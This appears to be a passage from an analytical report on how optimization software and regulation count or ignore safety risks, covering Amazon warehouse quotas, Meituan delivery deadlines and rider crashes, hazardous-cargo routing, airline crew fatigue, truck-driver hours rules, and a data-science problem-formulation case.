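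A 2021 California law requires warehouse employers to tell workers in writing how many tasks they must complete per hour and what discipline they face if they fall short. *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California's Warehouse Quotas* (California Department of Industrial Relations, 2024) announced a penalty of $5,901,700 for violations at two warehouses. 404 Media reported that this was $100 for each of 59,017 violations. Amazon had argued that it had no quotas because it evaluated workers against their peers, but the state rejected this. The violations concerned the missing written notices, although Fortune (2024) described the fine as a response to work so hard that it endangered employees. A company can comply with the notice requirement by publishing a very demanding quota.

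New York went further with a 2024 law on warehouse injuries. Bloomberg Government's *New York Offers Model on Amazon Warehouse Safety if Law Survives* reports that employers must hire safety experts to assess the risks and must carry out their recommendations, which could include lower quotas. Managers could not reject an expert's advice merely because it would slow the work. But the employer chooses the experts and may prefer ones who recommend training over a slower pace. The law also faces the objection that federal safety law overrides it, and the federal settlement may have strengthened that objection.

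Most of the New York law took effect in June 2025, and enforcement is only beginning. On October 6, 2026, a coalition of labor and community groups asked the state to investigate Amazon (International Brotherhood of Teamsters, *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations*, 2026). In early November, the state opened an investigation of JFK8, a Staten Island warehouse with about 6,000 workers, according to *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* by Open Society Foundations, which supports the union's campaign there. Workers told the foundation that Amazon had ignored one of the state's two warehouse laws and sidestepped the other.

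## Delivery deadlines and rider crashes

Food delivery riders, like warehouse pickers, work against a standard set by software. Theirs is a countdown on each order, and running a red light is one way to beat it. China has more than 10 million delivery riders, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). Meituan, the country's largest food delivery platform, has published enough about its algorithms to show many of the factors they include.

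### How Meituan assigns an order

Liang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*, describe a system that handles more than 60 million orders a day. Most of them work for Meituan. Every 30 seconds, the system matches a city's new orders to couriers in three steps:

1. It predicts the route each candidate courier would take with the new order added.
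2. It scores each match. A time score measures how late the order would be, and a distance score measures how much further the courier would travel.
3. It searches for the assignment with the best total score across the city.

At lunchtime a courier may get up to five orders for one route, so a delay at one restaurant can make several orders late.

The total is a weighted sum, but unlike the van's fixed *w*, the weights change during the day. Each objective has a target, based on past performance plus an adjustment that managers can tune. A quantity without a target gets no weight. When an objective falls short of its target, its weight rises, so if many orders are running late, lateness counts for more in the next rounds.

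Liang and colleagues mention no target or score for crashes. Early in the paper they write that couriers want decent wages "in a safe and stable environment", but when they set out the goals to balance, only the wages remain. Their formula does include a term for risk, but the risk is that food arrives late. Since nobody knows exactly when a restaurant will finish cooking, the program simulates many possible times and calculates

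score = (1 − α) × average of all cases + α × average of the worst cases.

The system tends to use a higher α at lunchtime and in extreme weather. It can already give extra weight to unlikely bad outcomes, but in a storm it applies that weight to late deliveries, not rider crashes.

Academic models of the problem make similar choices. *Partially Observable Learning for Multi-Platform Dispatch Optimization* (2026) maximizes revenue, minus compensation to customers for late orders, while minimizing the distance couriers travel. *Benchmarking Classical and Quantum Optimization Approaches for Rider-Order Assignment* (2026) combines distance, travel time, waiting and a fair division of orders. In *Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms*, Weng and Yu (2021) criticized platforms for neglecting riders and linked this neglect to risky driving, but their algorithm minimizes riders'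 waiting time, not their crash risk.

Lateness is easier to price than a crash because customers react to late deliveries, whereas much of the cost of a crash falls on the rider and on strangers. Mao et al. (2025), in *Faster deliveries and smarter order assignments for an on-demand meal delivery platform*, used transactions from a Chinese platform to study how early and late deliveries affect repeat orders.

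Better dispatching can still make delivery safer by shortening trips. Between 2019 and 2022, the average distance per Meituan order fell by about 24%. But the number of orders a full-time courier delivered each day rose by more than 109%, so on those averages each courier rode about 60% further per day. If the risk per kilometre stayed the same, the risk of a crash fell per order but rose per working day.

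Meituan can also lower the weight on punctuality. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when orders surged and couriers were scarce, the company tolerated late deliveries and made completing orders its objective.

### The deadline and the cost of missing it

Meituan explained how it sets delivery deadlines in September 2021, after public criticism. According to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021), the system makes four estimates and uses the longest. One is a machine learning model's estimate based on the order and local supply and demand. The other three, which Meituan calls "protection times", are based on conditions in the city, the usual length of each step of a delivery, and the distance.

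*A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022), an interview study, found that the deadline was typically about 30 minutes after the customer's order. Riders with more orders in hand got longer deadlines on new ones, and one rider called the time "usually enough". But when a restaurant was slow, a rider could report it and get extra time for that order, but not for the other orders the wait delayed.

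In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a six-month investigation of food delivery, translated into English by Chuang (2020), a left-wing collective. It reported that gig riders lost half their fee if an order was even a minute late. One rider gave a typical fee as 6.5 yuan, a little under a dollar, so a late order would cost him or her 3.25 yuan. Riders earned an average of 7,700 yuan a month in 2021, or about 0.55 yuan a minute for someone working nine hours a day, 26 days a month. Missing a deadline by one minute therefore cost a rider about as much as six minutes of work earned. Once the deadline had passed, the penalty gave the rider no further reason to hurry with that order.

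### How a deadline can shorten itself

*Renwu* described a loop in which riders break traffic rules to arrive on time, their faster trips enter the data, and the system sets a shorter deadline for the next riders. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called the riders' rule-breaking an "inverse algorithm".

In an invented example, five typical trips take 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34 minutes if riders obey traffic rules. Each week the platform sets the deadline one minute above the previous week's average. Riders who would be late break just enough rules to arrive exactly on time.

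| Week | Deadline (minutes) | Recorded trips (minutes) | Average | Trips that break rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0 | 26, 28, 30, 31, 31 | 29.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 30.2 | 26, 28, 30, 30.2, 30.2 | 28.9 | 2 |
| 3 | 29.9 | 26, 28, 29.9, 29.9, 29.9 | 28.7 | 3 |
| Eventually | 29.5 | 26, 28, 29.5, 29.5, 29.5 | 28.5 | 3 |

The deadline falls by a minute and a half although the roads haven't changed, and a trip that a rider could at first finish on time legally now requires breaking the rules. The loop then stops because the two easiest trips keep the average from falling further. A four-minute margin would have prevented the drop. The deadline would have started at 34 minutes, every rider could have met it legally, and the average would have stayed at 30.

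Deleting the illegal trips from the data would tighten the deadline even more. In the first week, it would remove the two hardest trips and leave an average of 28 minutes, so the next deadline would be 29. The platform instead has to estimate how long those trips would have taken at legal speeds. Meituan's rule of using the longest of four estimates helps only if at least one of them doesn't depend on how fast riders have been going. An estimate based on how long each step usually takes could shrink as the recorded trips get shorter.

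Some links in the loop are well documented. Many riders told *Renwu* that they broke rules to be on time, and one estimated that riding against traffic saved five minutes per order. Synced's *Meituan Drives Instant Food Delivery With AI Super Brain* (2019) reported that Meituan tracked riders' movements and used their delivery times to predict later arrivals. *MRGRP* (2025) describes a route prediction model, deployed at Meituan, that learned from 10 million real courier routes and reduced the average error in arrival times by 14.61%. If riders broke traffic rules on the trips used for training, a model could accurately predict arrival times that they can't meet legally.

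The remaining link, that faster trips led to shorter deadlines, is an inference. The companies refused to discuss their algorithms with *Renwu*, and nobody outside them can tell how much of any reduction in deadlines came from riders breaking rules. Deadlines did fall. A former Meituan station manager said that the limit for a three-kilometre delivery was an hour in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018, and that the platform had sent "speed up" notices. Cuts of 15 and 7 minutes look more like management decisions than gradual adjustments by a model. Restaurants may also have begun preparing food faster, which would allow shorter deadlines without faster riding.

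The loop would not explain every illegal route either. Some riders complained that Meituan's navigation sent them against traffic, in one case for nearly two kilometres. A blogger who worked briefly as a rider found that the app gave walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic. That is a simpler explanation than an algorithm that had learned illegal shortcuts.

### What the crash counts can show

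Parcel and food delivery were involved in 117 road crashes in Shanghai in 2017, which killed 9 people and injured 134, according to Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020). *Renwu* cited Chengdu police figures for 2018 that recorded 196 crashes involving delivery riders, with 155 people killed or injured.

These counts show that delivery work causes serious harm. But without the number of orders or kilometres ridden, they can't show whether riders crash more often than other people on electric scooters, or whether their crash rate rose as deadlines got shorter. Orders were growing quickly, so crashes could have increased even if each trip had become safer. The Shanghai figure also includes parcel couriers, who don't deliver meals to a 30-minute deadline.

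Sun Ping, who had been in contact with nearly a hundred riders over four years, told *Renwu* that shrinking deadlines must be the most important cause of the growing number of crashes. Interviews are good evidence of why riders run red lights, but they can't show how many crashes a five-minute cut in the deadline causes. Measuring that would require comparing similar riders with different deadlines.

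Meituan is one of the few companies large enough to test whether longer deadlines reduce crashes. It could give randomly chosen riders five extra minutes and compare their crashes with everyone else's. Detecting a 10% fall in crashes would have taken the van company 82 years, but Meituan delivers enough orders to do it in about five days if each order were a separate trip. Since riders carry several orders on a trip, the test might take a few weeks, or longer if the company could include only some cities. Insurance claims would supply part of the crash count, but most of the riders Sun Ping talked to dealt with minor injuries themselves, and many told her that claiming was too complicated.

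In one experiment, Liang and colleagues changed how uncertain cooking times were handled, for at least two weeks in each of nine cities. The change raised the on-time rate by 0.27 percentage points and shortened the average distance by 1.2%. Their experiments were not designed to study crashes, and they report no crash results. The rarity of crashes is a weak excuse for leaving them out at a company of this size.

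### New rules and longer deadlines

The day after *Renwu* published its article, Meituan announced eight minutes of flexible time for riders and longer deadlines in bad weather. Ele.me, its main rival, let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, which critics saw as passing the responsibility to customers.

In July 2021, seven government agencies issued guidelines that asked platforms for looser deadlines, insurance, and pay above the minimum wage. A regulation on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, requires companies that schedule work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. Hema (盒马), Alibaba's grocery chain, now states in a notice to riders that it never aims for the shortest time or the strictest algorithm. The notice lists delivery time, distance and workload among the factors in its dispatching, but not how they are weighted.

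Seow and Zhang interviewed more than a dozen riders for the news agency AFP later in 2021, and the riders reported little change. One said he now had 30 minutes to deliver a two-kilometre order, down from 40 or 50. Meituan replied that it put rider safety first and that riders could contest unfair fines.

Meituan then began accounting for red lights in stages. In June 2022 it started adding the average wait at traffic lights to its deadlines across China, according to 马江博说趋势 (2026), in *等红灯不再扣时间，系统开始替骑手“停表”*, a column that follows the company's account. A rider who waits longer than average still has to make up the difference, so one who waits six minutes when the deadline allows three has to save three minutes elsewhere.

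On July 31, 2026, Meituan launched a feature in Suzhou that extends the deadline of each order a rider is carrying by the actual time the rider waits at red lights. It combines live signal data from the traffic police with the rider's position and route. By mid-August it also covered Wuxi and parts of Beijing. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) reported that Taobao Flash, Alibaba's delivery service, had started the same system in Suzhou and Qingdao.

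The pause extends the deadline by the length of the wait, so running a 90-second red light no longer helps a rider meet it. Riders paid by the order still have a reason to hurry, because the wait takes working time worth about 0.8 yuan at the earnings above, but that is much less than the 3.25 yuan for a late order. *“红灯停表”试点征求建议，美团：安全和收入不应成为骑手的选择题* (陈, 2026) reports that a rider at a meeting asked whether the waits would count towards the app's fatigue limit, because he wanted to deliver more orders and earn more.

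The red-light pause also doesn't help some riders. *“红灯停表”让守规矩的骑手不再“吃亏”* (2026), a Beijing Daily report on its first month, found that the pause worked only with Meituan's own navigation open, which many experienced riders don't use.

Sixth Tone also reports that the arrival times shown to customers will assume an average speed of no more than 15 kilometres an hour. This change could matter more for the loop, because if the platforms apply the same limit to riders' deadlines, faster riding can't shorten the travel time they allow.

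The platforms announced these changes together. 韩 (2026) reports in *骑手不需再为等灯延时买单* that market regulators from Beijing and Shanghai had brought Meituan, Taobao Flash and JD together. A company that loosens its deadlines alone may lose customers to a faster rival, and a joint change avoids this problem. *Renwu* had found that restaurants, too, preferred delivery stations whose riders arrived quickly.

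### Fines, weather and rest in 2026

In August 2025, Meituan promised to abolish lateness fines for its crowdsourced riders by the end of the year. TMTPost's *Meituan to Fully Eliminate Overtime Penalties for Delivery Riders* (2025) described the replacement system, which gives riders points for punctual deliveries and deducts them for late ones. Wang's *Food delivery platforms to abolish late-delivery fines* (2025) reported that Ele.me was testing a similar system by October. The fines ended in early 2026, according to Ji's *Delivery platform reforms prioritize riders' safety over speed* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily.

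Some platforms still penalize riders for late deliveries. In September 2026, Xinhua cited China's cyberspace regulator as saying that platforms had "reduced or removed" these penalties. A JD rider told the Beijing Daily that he could be up to seven minutes late without a penalty, so longer delays are still penalized. Points can also work like fines, because a late delivery indirectly costs a rider money if points determine bonuses or access to orders.

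Riders now get more time in bad weather. In Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026), a rider in Tianjin says that the limit for a 30-minute order rose to about 50 minutes during heavy rain. Some platforms also pay extra for orders delivered in the rain. The extra time makes each trip less hurried, but the extra pay encourages people to ride when roads are most slippery. In August 2026, delivery services in parts of Suzhou stopped altogether during a typhoon. Stopping deliveries protects riders more reliably but costs them the day's income.

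Limits on working hours and on the number of orders act as constraints. Meituan introduced a nationwide fatigue limit and revised it in 2025, according to *美团“红灯停表”悄悄按下了骑手计时器的暂停键* (摩根商研所, 2026). Wang mentions mandatory breaks at both large platforms. Li Xincang, a Beijing rider and Ji's main source, said the system once gave riders up to 12 orders at a time and now stops at six or seven.

Meituan also monitors red-light running, riding against traffic and speeding. Riders with too many violations must attend training, which can take an hour or two including travel, or lose access to orders the following week. These violations are surrogate safety measures, and Meituan could use them to judge its own assignments as well as its riders. If riders carrying six orders run more red lights than riders carrying four, the dispatch program could weigh the extra violations against the distance saved.

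There is little evidence that these changes have reduced crashes. Meituan said after two weeks that red-light running had kept falling in the Suzhou pilot areas, but it published no figures. Ji's statement that the danger of crashes has fallen significantly comes from Li, who leads a team of more than 110 Meituan riders. A Meituan rider of the same name in Beijing also praises the red-light pause in 陈's article and the Beijing Daily report. He may well be right about his own experience, but the three articles that quote him are not three independent sources. None of the 2025 and 2026 reports compares crashes before and after the changes, and most rely on the platforms, officials or riders chosen for interviews in state media.

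### Ten-minute delivery in India

Indian grocery apps advertised delivery in ten minutes. *Predicting Time Pressure of Powered Two-Wheeler Riders for Proactive Safety Interventions* (2026) cites Indian press reports that link the practice to rash driving, lower income and pressure on riders.

Riders can meet a short delivery promise without riding fast, because these companies deliver from small warehouses near their customers. If packing takes three minutes of a ten-minute promise, the rider has seven minutes on the road, enough for 1.75 kilometres at 15 kilometres an hour. A two-minute red light reduces that to 1.25 kilometres. Riders can keep the promise legally if the company accepts only nearby orders and allows for the lights, but they have little time to spare for a slow packer or a locked gate.

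In January 2026, Blinkit, one of the largest of these apps, dropped the ten-minute promise from its branding after India's labour minister pressed the companies to do so. That may make customers more patient, but it doesn't by itself change the time a rider gets, the distance to the customer or what the rider loses by arriving late.

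## Systems that do count risk

Navigation apps, warehouses and delivery platforms have so much in common that comparing them only with each other can't show which shared feature led them to leave out risk. Some other transport systems do count risk. US states compare the danger to the public when they choose routes for hazardous cargo, airlines schedule crews within legal duty limits, and long-distance truck drivers must stop after a set number of hours. The table records the same five facts about each.

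| | Hazardous cargo | Airline crew fatigue | Truck drivers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| How rare is the harm? | Very rare, but one release can hurt many people | Roughly one fatal accident in several million flights | Rare per trip, thousands of deaths a year |
| Did a usable measure exist? | Accident rates and census counts | Hours on duty, later predicted alertness | Hours driven |
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly people near the road | Passengers and crew | Mostly people in other vehicles |
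| Does a law require counting it? | Yes, when a state designates a route | Yes, through duty limits | Yes, through limits on hours |
| Term or constraint? | A term when the state compares routes, a constraint for the carrier | A constraint, sometimes with a term added | A constraint |

Serious harm is rare in all three cases and other people bear much of it, so neither fact is enough to keep risk out of a system. Each case had a usable measure of risk, but Amazon had one too, so a measure alone doesn't explain the difference. The clearest difference between these cases and a navigation app is legal, since the app has no duty to consider crashes when it picks a route. That doesn't prove the law made the difference, because legislators may act only where harm is highly visible and already measurable.

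### Three roads for a tanker

A van crash mostly hurts people on the road, but a leaking chlorine tanker can poison people in their homes. Researchers who route such cargo therefore divide each road into segments and estimate two numbers for every segment: *p_i*, the probability of an accident that releases the cargo there, and *c_i*, the number of people the release would reach. They combine these in different ways:

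- Expected consequence is Σ *p_i* × *c_i*, the expected harm added up over the segments.
- Population exposed is the number of people who live close enough to any part of the road to be in danger.
- Accident probability is Σ *p_i*, which ignores who lives nearby.

In this example with invented figures, a tanker can take any of three roads. Each road has ten similar segments, and a release affects one of them, so it reaches a tenth of the people living along the road.

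| Road | Releases per million trips | People along the road | People reached by one release | Expected people reached per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway through the city | **1** | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Farm road | 8 | **2,000** | 200 | 1,600 |
| Ring road | 3 | 4,000 | 400 | **1,200** |

Each formula leads to a different choice of road. The motorway has the fewest releases, but each one reaches 5,000 people. The farm road has the fewest neighbours, and it would still rank first on the population measure if every bend were icy, because that measure leaves out the likelihood of a release. The ring road has the lowest expected consequence, which accounts for both the number of releases and the number of people each one reaches.

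Some planners also give disasters extra weight by raising *c_i* to a power above 1. If they square it, the farm road wins again, with a score of 320,000 against 480,000 for the ring road, although using it is likely to harm more people in the long run. Better accident data can't settle whether one release that reaches 400 people is worse than two that reach 200 each, because that is a judgment about values.

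### What the law asks of states and carriers

For non-radioactive cargo, eCFR's *§ 397.71 Federal standards*, part of the US transport regulations, lists 13 factors that a state or Indian tribe must consider before it designates a route. They include population density, accident history, the type of highway, emergency services, weather, delays and the effect on commerce. The state or tribe must also find that the route enhances public safety, using either a 1989 federal guide or an equivalent analysis.

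Congress required states to consider these factors but left their relative importance open. According to the 1994 rule in the Federal Register (1994), the US government's daily journal of regulations, the statute prohibits the Secretary of Transportation from assigning them specific weights. The regulation does say how large a reduction in risk justifies a detour for through traffic:

| Risk on the current route, compared with the detour | What the state may do |
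|---|---|
| At least 50% higher | Impose the detour |
| Higher, but by less than 50% | Impose it only if it adds no more than 25 miles or 25% to the affected part of the trip, whichever is shorter |
| The same or lower | Nothing |

By expected consequence, the motorway is more than four times as risky as the ring road, so the state could move the tankers to the ring road. If the tankers were using the farm road instead, the risk would be a third higher than on the ring road, and the detour limit would apply. The ring road could then add at most 15 miles to a 60-mile stretch. A state that counted only accident probability would keep the tankers on the motorway, since releases are three times as likely on the ring road. That analysis would be hard to defend because the state is required to consider population density.

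The threshold is cruder than a full risk term. A 30-mile detour is illegal if the current route is 49% riskier than the detour, but may be legal if it is 50% riskier. Because the test uses a ratio, it treats a road with two tankers a year the same as one with two thousand. A weighted objective would compare the total harm prevented with the total cost of the extra miles.

The state does the risk analysis, which a small delivery company would struggle to do. Its analysts can take population from census maps and use accident records for the roads. *HM Highway Routing Route Plan Guidance Report and Appendices* (2009) aimed to give state officials guidance and a tool for this analysis. The state must also notify neighbouring states at least 60 days ahead and give the public 30 days to comment. The carrier then only has to follow the route, which its software can treat as a constraint without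 estimating risk.

Where no state route applies, the carrier chooses its own route. That route must avoid heavily populated areas, crowds, tunnels, narrow streets and alleys, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. The regulation allows exceptions when there is no practicable alternative, but not for operating convenience. For radioactive cargo, the rules described in the Federal Register (1992) required carriers to consider accident rates, transit time, population density, time of day and day of the week.

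A carrier that ignores these duties risks fines, and people hurt by a release can sue it. For the most dangerous cargoes, federal law requires $5 million of insurance or similar coverage, compared with $750,000 for ordinary freight. But $5 million is about a third of the official value of preventing one death. A small carrier could go bankrupt after a serious release and leave the victims with most of the cost, so liability alone would give it too little reason to avoid the city. The routing rule applies to the carrier regardless of how much it would have to pay.

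### Legal hours and tired pilots

An airline's scheduling program starts with a list of flights and builds thousands of possible work trips, called pairings, that begin and end at a crew's home base. It then solves

minimize Σ cost_*j* × *x_j*, with every flight in exactly one chosen pairing,

where *x_j* is 1 if the airline uses pairing *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The program rejects pairings that break a duty limit. Among the rest, a pairing five minutes inside the limit scores no worse than one with hours to spare.

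Since January 2014, US rules have allowed a two-pilot passenger crew between 9 and 14 hours on duty, depending on when the duty starts and how many flights it includes. Congress ordered new rules after a crash near Buffalo, New York, killed 50 people in 2009. Investigators concluded that fatigue had probably impaired the pilots but couldn't determine how much it had contributed to the crash. The Federal Aviation Administration left cargo airlines under older limits because it estimated that the new ones would cost them far more than the benefits were worth. A cargo crash usually kills fewer people, so preventing one had a lower dollar value, which helped determine which pilots the constraint would cover.

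Two legal duties of the same length can leave a pilot in very different states. Sleep researchers predict the difference with models such as the three-process model of Torbjörn Åkerstedt and Simon Folkard. In simplified form,

alertness = *S* + *C*.

*S* is the effect of sleep. It starts at about 14 after a full night and decays towards 2.4 while the person is awake:

*S* = 2.4 + (*S* at waking − 2.4) × exp(−0.0353 × hours awake)

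*C* is the effect of the body clock, which peaks in the late afternoon:

*C* = 2.5 × cos(2π × (time of day − 16.8) / 24)

A total below about 7 means the person is likely to be sleepy. The table applies the model to a pilot who wakes at 7 a.m. and works nine hours. That workday is legal on either schedule if no more than eight of the hours are in flight.

| Duty | *S* at the end | *C* at the end | Alertness |
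|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 to 20:00 | 9.7 | +1.7 | 11.4 |
| 20:00 to 05:00, no nap | 7.7 | −2.5 | 5.2 |
| 20:00 to 05:00, after a nap from 15:00 to 18:00 | 9.8 | −2.5 | 7.3 |

A scheduler can add predicted fatigue, with a weight, to the cost of each pairing, and the program will then choose a somewhat more expensive schedule if it avoids the worst nights. Boeing and Jeppesen, a supplier of crew scheduling software, developed the Boeing Alertness Model for this purpose. The duty limits remain as constraints, so fatigue is both a constraint and a term in the objective. The airline doesn't know whether the pilot napped, so the program has to assume a sleep pattern, and in this example the assumption changes the result by two points.

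Some of the best evidence that such models predict accidents comes from railways. In a 2006 study for the US Federal Railroad Administration, Steven Hursh and colleagues used a similar model, which airlines also use, to score train crews' work schedules before 400 accidents caused by human error and 1,000 with other causes. Human-error accidents were 65% more likely than chance when the predicted score was at its lowest, but the other accidents showed no such pattern. This is reassuring because a model that only picked out busy or dangerous hours would probably have predicted both kinds.

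The result doesn't give an airline a weight in dollars per point of alertness. Flying differs from driving a train, and the models predict an average person's alertness, but people differ greatly in how they cope with lost sleep. Airline crashes are also far too rare for one company to test whether its new schedules prevent any, so researchers check the models against pilots' reaction times, sleep records and ratings of their own sleepiness. These checks can support a rough weight for comparing two legal schedules, which a duty limit treats as equal.

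### Logging devices and truck drivers' hours

US truck drivers may generally drive up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day. Combination trucks, which pull trailers, were involved in roughly 3,000 fatal crashes a year from 2016 to 2021, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024). About 500 truck drivers died each year, along with 2,800 people in other vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that up to 20% of bus and large-truck crashes involve fatigued drivers.

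Drivers used to record their hours on paper and often falsified them. Since December 18, 2017, nearly all have had to use an electronic logging device, which detects when the truck is moving. The transport department had forecast that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

Saved lives were a small part of the official case for the electronic logging device mandate. FMCSA's *The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress* (2023) gives annual benefits of $3.010 million and costs of $1.836 million. These figures must be in billions, since the same report puts the yearly cost of a single device at $166 to $419. Only $572 million of the expected benefit came from fewer crashes, which would not have covered the mandate's costs. Almost all the rest came from saved paperwork.

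The devices limit hours, but carriers still pay most long-distance drivers by the mile, which gives them a reason to work long hours. Suppose a driver used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours, averaging 55 miles an hour. At the same speed, the 11-hour limit allows 605 miles, so at 60 cents a mile the driver loses $33 a day. Averaging 60 miles an hour would restore the lost pay. The National Academies cite estimates by Beilock that 33% to 43% of truckers carrying produce or refrigerated loads from Florida could not arrive on schedule without speeding or breaking the hours rules.

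Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested whether drivers responded this way. They used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier served as a control group, because the mandate changed little for them. The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates

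effect = change at small carriers − change at large carriers.

If bad weather raised crashes equally for everyone, the subtraction would remove it.

*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an earlier MH&L News article by the same researchers, gives the raw changes. Independent owner-operators, who drive their own trucks under their own licence to carry freight, had intentional hours violations in 10.6% of inspections before the mandate and 6.0% under strict enforcement. These figures are weekly averages for roughly the first eight months of 2017 and of 2018.

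| Carrier | Unsafe driving violations | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | +43.4% | +11.6% |
| Carriers with 2 to 6 trucks | +18.6% | Similar rise |
| Large carriers | +6.5% | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

Unsafe driving violations by owner-operators rose by about 35% relative to the large carriers. The later journal article estimated a 26% rise for one-truck carriers and a 43% fall in hours violations, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. The unsafe driving violations included speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes. Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to large ones and may have risen.

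These changes could plausibly cancel out. A 2006 government study of 967 truck crashes, which the National Academies summarize, found fatigue in 13% of cases and driving too fast for conditions in 22.9%. A 43% fall in fatigue crashes would reduce total crashes by 5.6%, while a 26% rise in crashes involving excessive speed would increase them by 6.0%. This check is rough because analysts judged which factors were present, not whether removing one would have prevented the crash, and because crashes need not rise or fall in proportion to violations.

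The increase in unsafe driving is less certain than the fall in hours violations. Freight was in high demand in 2018, which gave independent drivers a strong reason to hurry with or without a logging device. Scott and colleagues controlled for total freight spending, but that may not be enough if small carriers respond more strongly to a boom. The National Academies cite evidence that owner-operators were especially likely to break the hours rules when freight rates were high. Employees of large carriers don't gain from higher rates in the same way, so they are an imperfect comparison.

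### Evidence since the mandate

Later figures also show a drop in recorded hours violations, but the effect on crashes remains unclear. FMCSA found hours violations in 1.19% of driver inspections in December 2017 and 0.77% in December 2021. These shares are lower than those Scott and colleagues reported, partly because the agency counted only breaches of the time limits, while the researchers also counted false and missing logs. FMCSA said that new hours rules, pandemic exemptions and a drug-testing database had made it difficult to isolate the devices' effect on safety.

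The evidence on speeding is mixed. FreightWaves' *DOT* reports that the share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023. Those figures start after the mandate, so they can't show that it caused the increase. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, a critic named Bryan disputed that speeding had gone up, but not the finding on crashes. He said carriers often buy the devices as part of systems that also report a truck's speed to managers, which makes drivers slow down. Both accounts could be right, because an owner-operator with one truck has no manager to see the speed data.

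In fleets that installed the devices before the mandate, trucks with them had lower crash rates than trucks without them, which is evidence against the idea that the devices always displace risk. But these fleets were mostly large and had installed the devices by choice, so they may also have managed their drivers more carefully than a small carrier that waited for the deadline.

The 2020 changes to the hours rules offer another, weaker test. Overdrive's *FMCSA to Congress* reports that hours violations rose significantly after the changes, while crashes and deaths stayed mostly flat. If violations reliably tracked crash risk, crashes should probably have risen too, unless the pandemic hid the increase. Violation counts are useful for enforcement, but a regulator that watched only those counts would have judged the original mandate a clear success.

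The limit may also have pushed risk into work that the device can't detect. The device records driving automatically, but drivers report their other work themselves. Waiting at a loading dock uses up the 14-hour day and is usually unpaid, so some drivers record it as time off. A driver who has spent four hours at a dock can then start driving with those hours logged as rest. Such entries don't show up as speeding or hours violations unless an inspector catches them.

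So a limit on hours probably did move some risk into faster driving at small carriers, though the size of the shift is uncertain. The limit may still be worthwhile, since without one a driver can be both tired and speeding. Regulators could add a second constraint, such as a device that caps a truck's speed. A foundation run by the owner-operators' association warned in Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals* that safety advocates might use the study to argue for such devices. Unlike a speed cap, hourly pay would weaken drivers' reason to hurry. The National Academies found no randomized trial that had compared hourly with per-mile pay for commercial truck drivers, so the effect of hourly pay on crashes remains unknown.

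## How project teams choose what to optimize

Regulators require airlines and truck drivers to count hours, but most software has no such rule, so the people who build it decide what to count. A manager states a broad aim, such as better sales leads or healthier patients, and a team looks in its database for something to represent that aim. In a predictive model, this is the target variable, the recorded outcome that engineers train the model to predict. The company then ranks people or options by the prediction, so the target works much like an objective function. A harm that the target leaves out affects the ranking only if it happens to rise or fall with the target.

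### From a good lead to a credit score

For *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), one of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. The paper follows a project at a subsidiary it calls CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. The project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The team restated this aim several times:

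1. A good lead brings the dealer business. The business staff took this to mean a person whose loan the dealer could finance.
2. Dealers differ in whom they approve, so the model would match each person with the dealer most likely to say yes. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads that year, but few dealers reported which ones they approved, and they had little reason to. The data scientists said they didn't have enough data.
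3. People with higher credit scores get more approvals, so the team decided to predict credit scores instead. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges, because US law barred it from getting exact scores without consent.
4. Different suppliers used different, overlapping ranges. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval, so the target became a yes or no: is the score above 500?

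The last version failed too. Many leads had scores of 476–525, on both sides of the threshold, and the best models did only slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by postal area didn't help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but couldn't tell whether it would help without buying it. Two months later the company halted the project.

Each substitution was reasonable, but the errors accumulate. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between lead quality and financing, between financing and dealers' decisions, and between dealers' decisions and credit scores. If the errors at each step are unrelated, the correlation between credit scores and lead quality is only 0.8³, or about 0.51, so credit scores account for about a quarter of the variation in lead quality. These correlations are invented because CarCorp had no measure of lead quality to check them against.

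Restating the problem also changed who might get a loan. Under the matching version, nearly everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer, while the threshold could exclude everyone with a credit score below 500. Passi and Barocas don't call either version clearly fairer, because matching would have repeated any bias in the dealers' past decisions. The staff did not explicitly debate such effects. The researchers judged that business needs, cost and the available data shaped the problem much more than anyone's values did.

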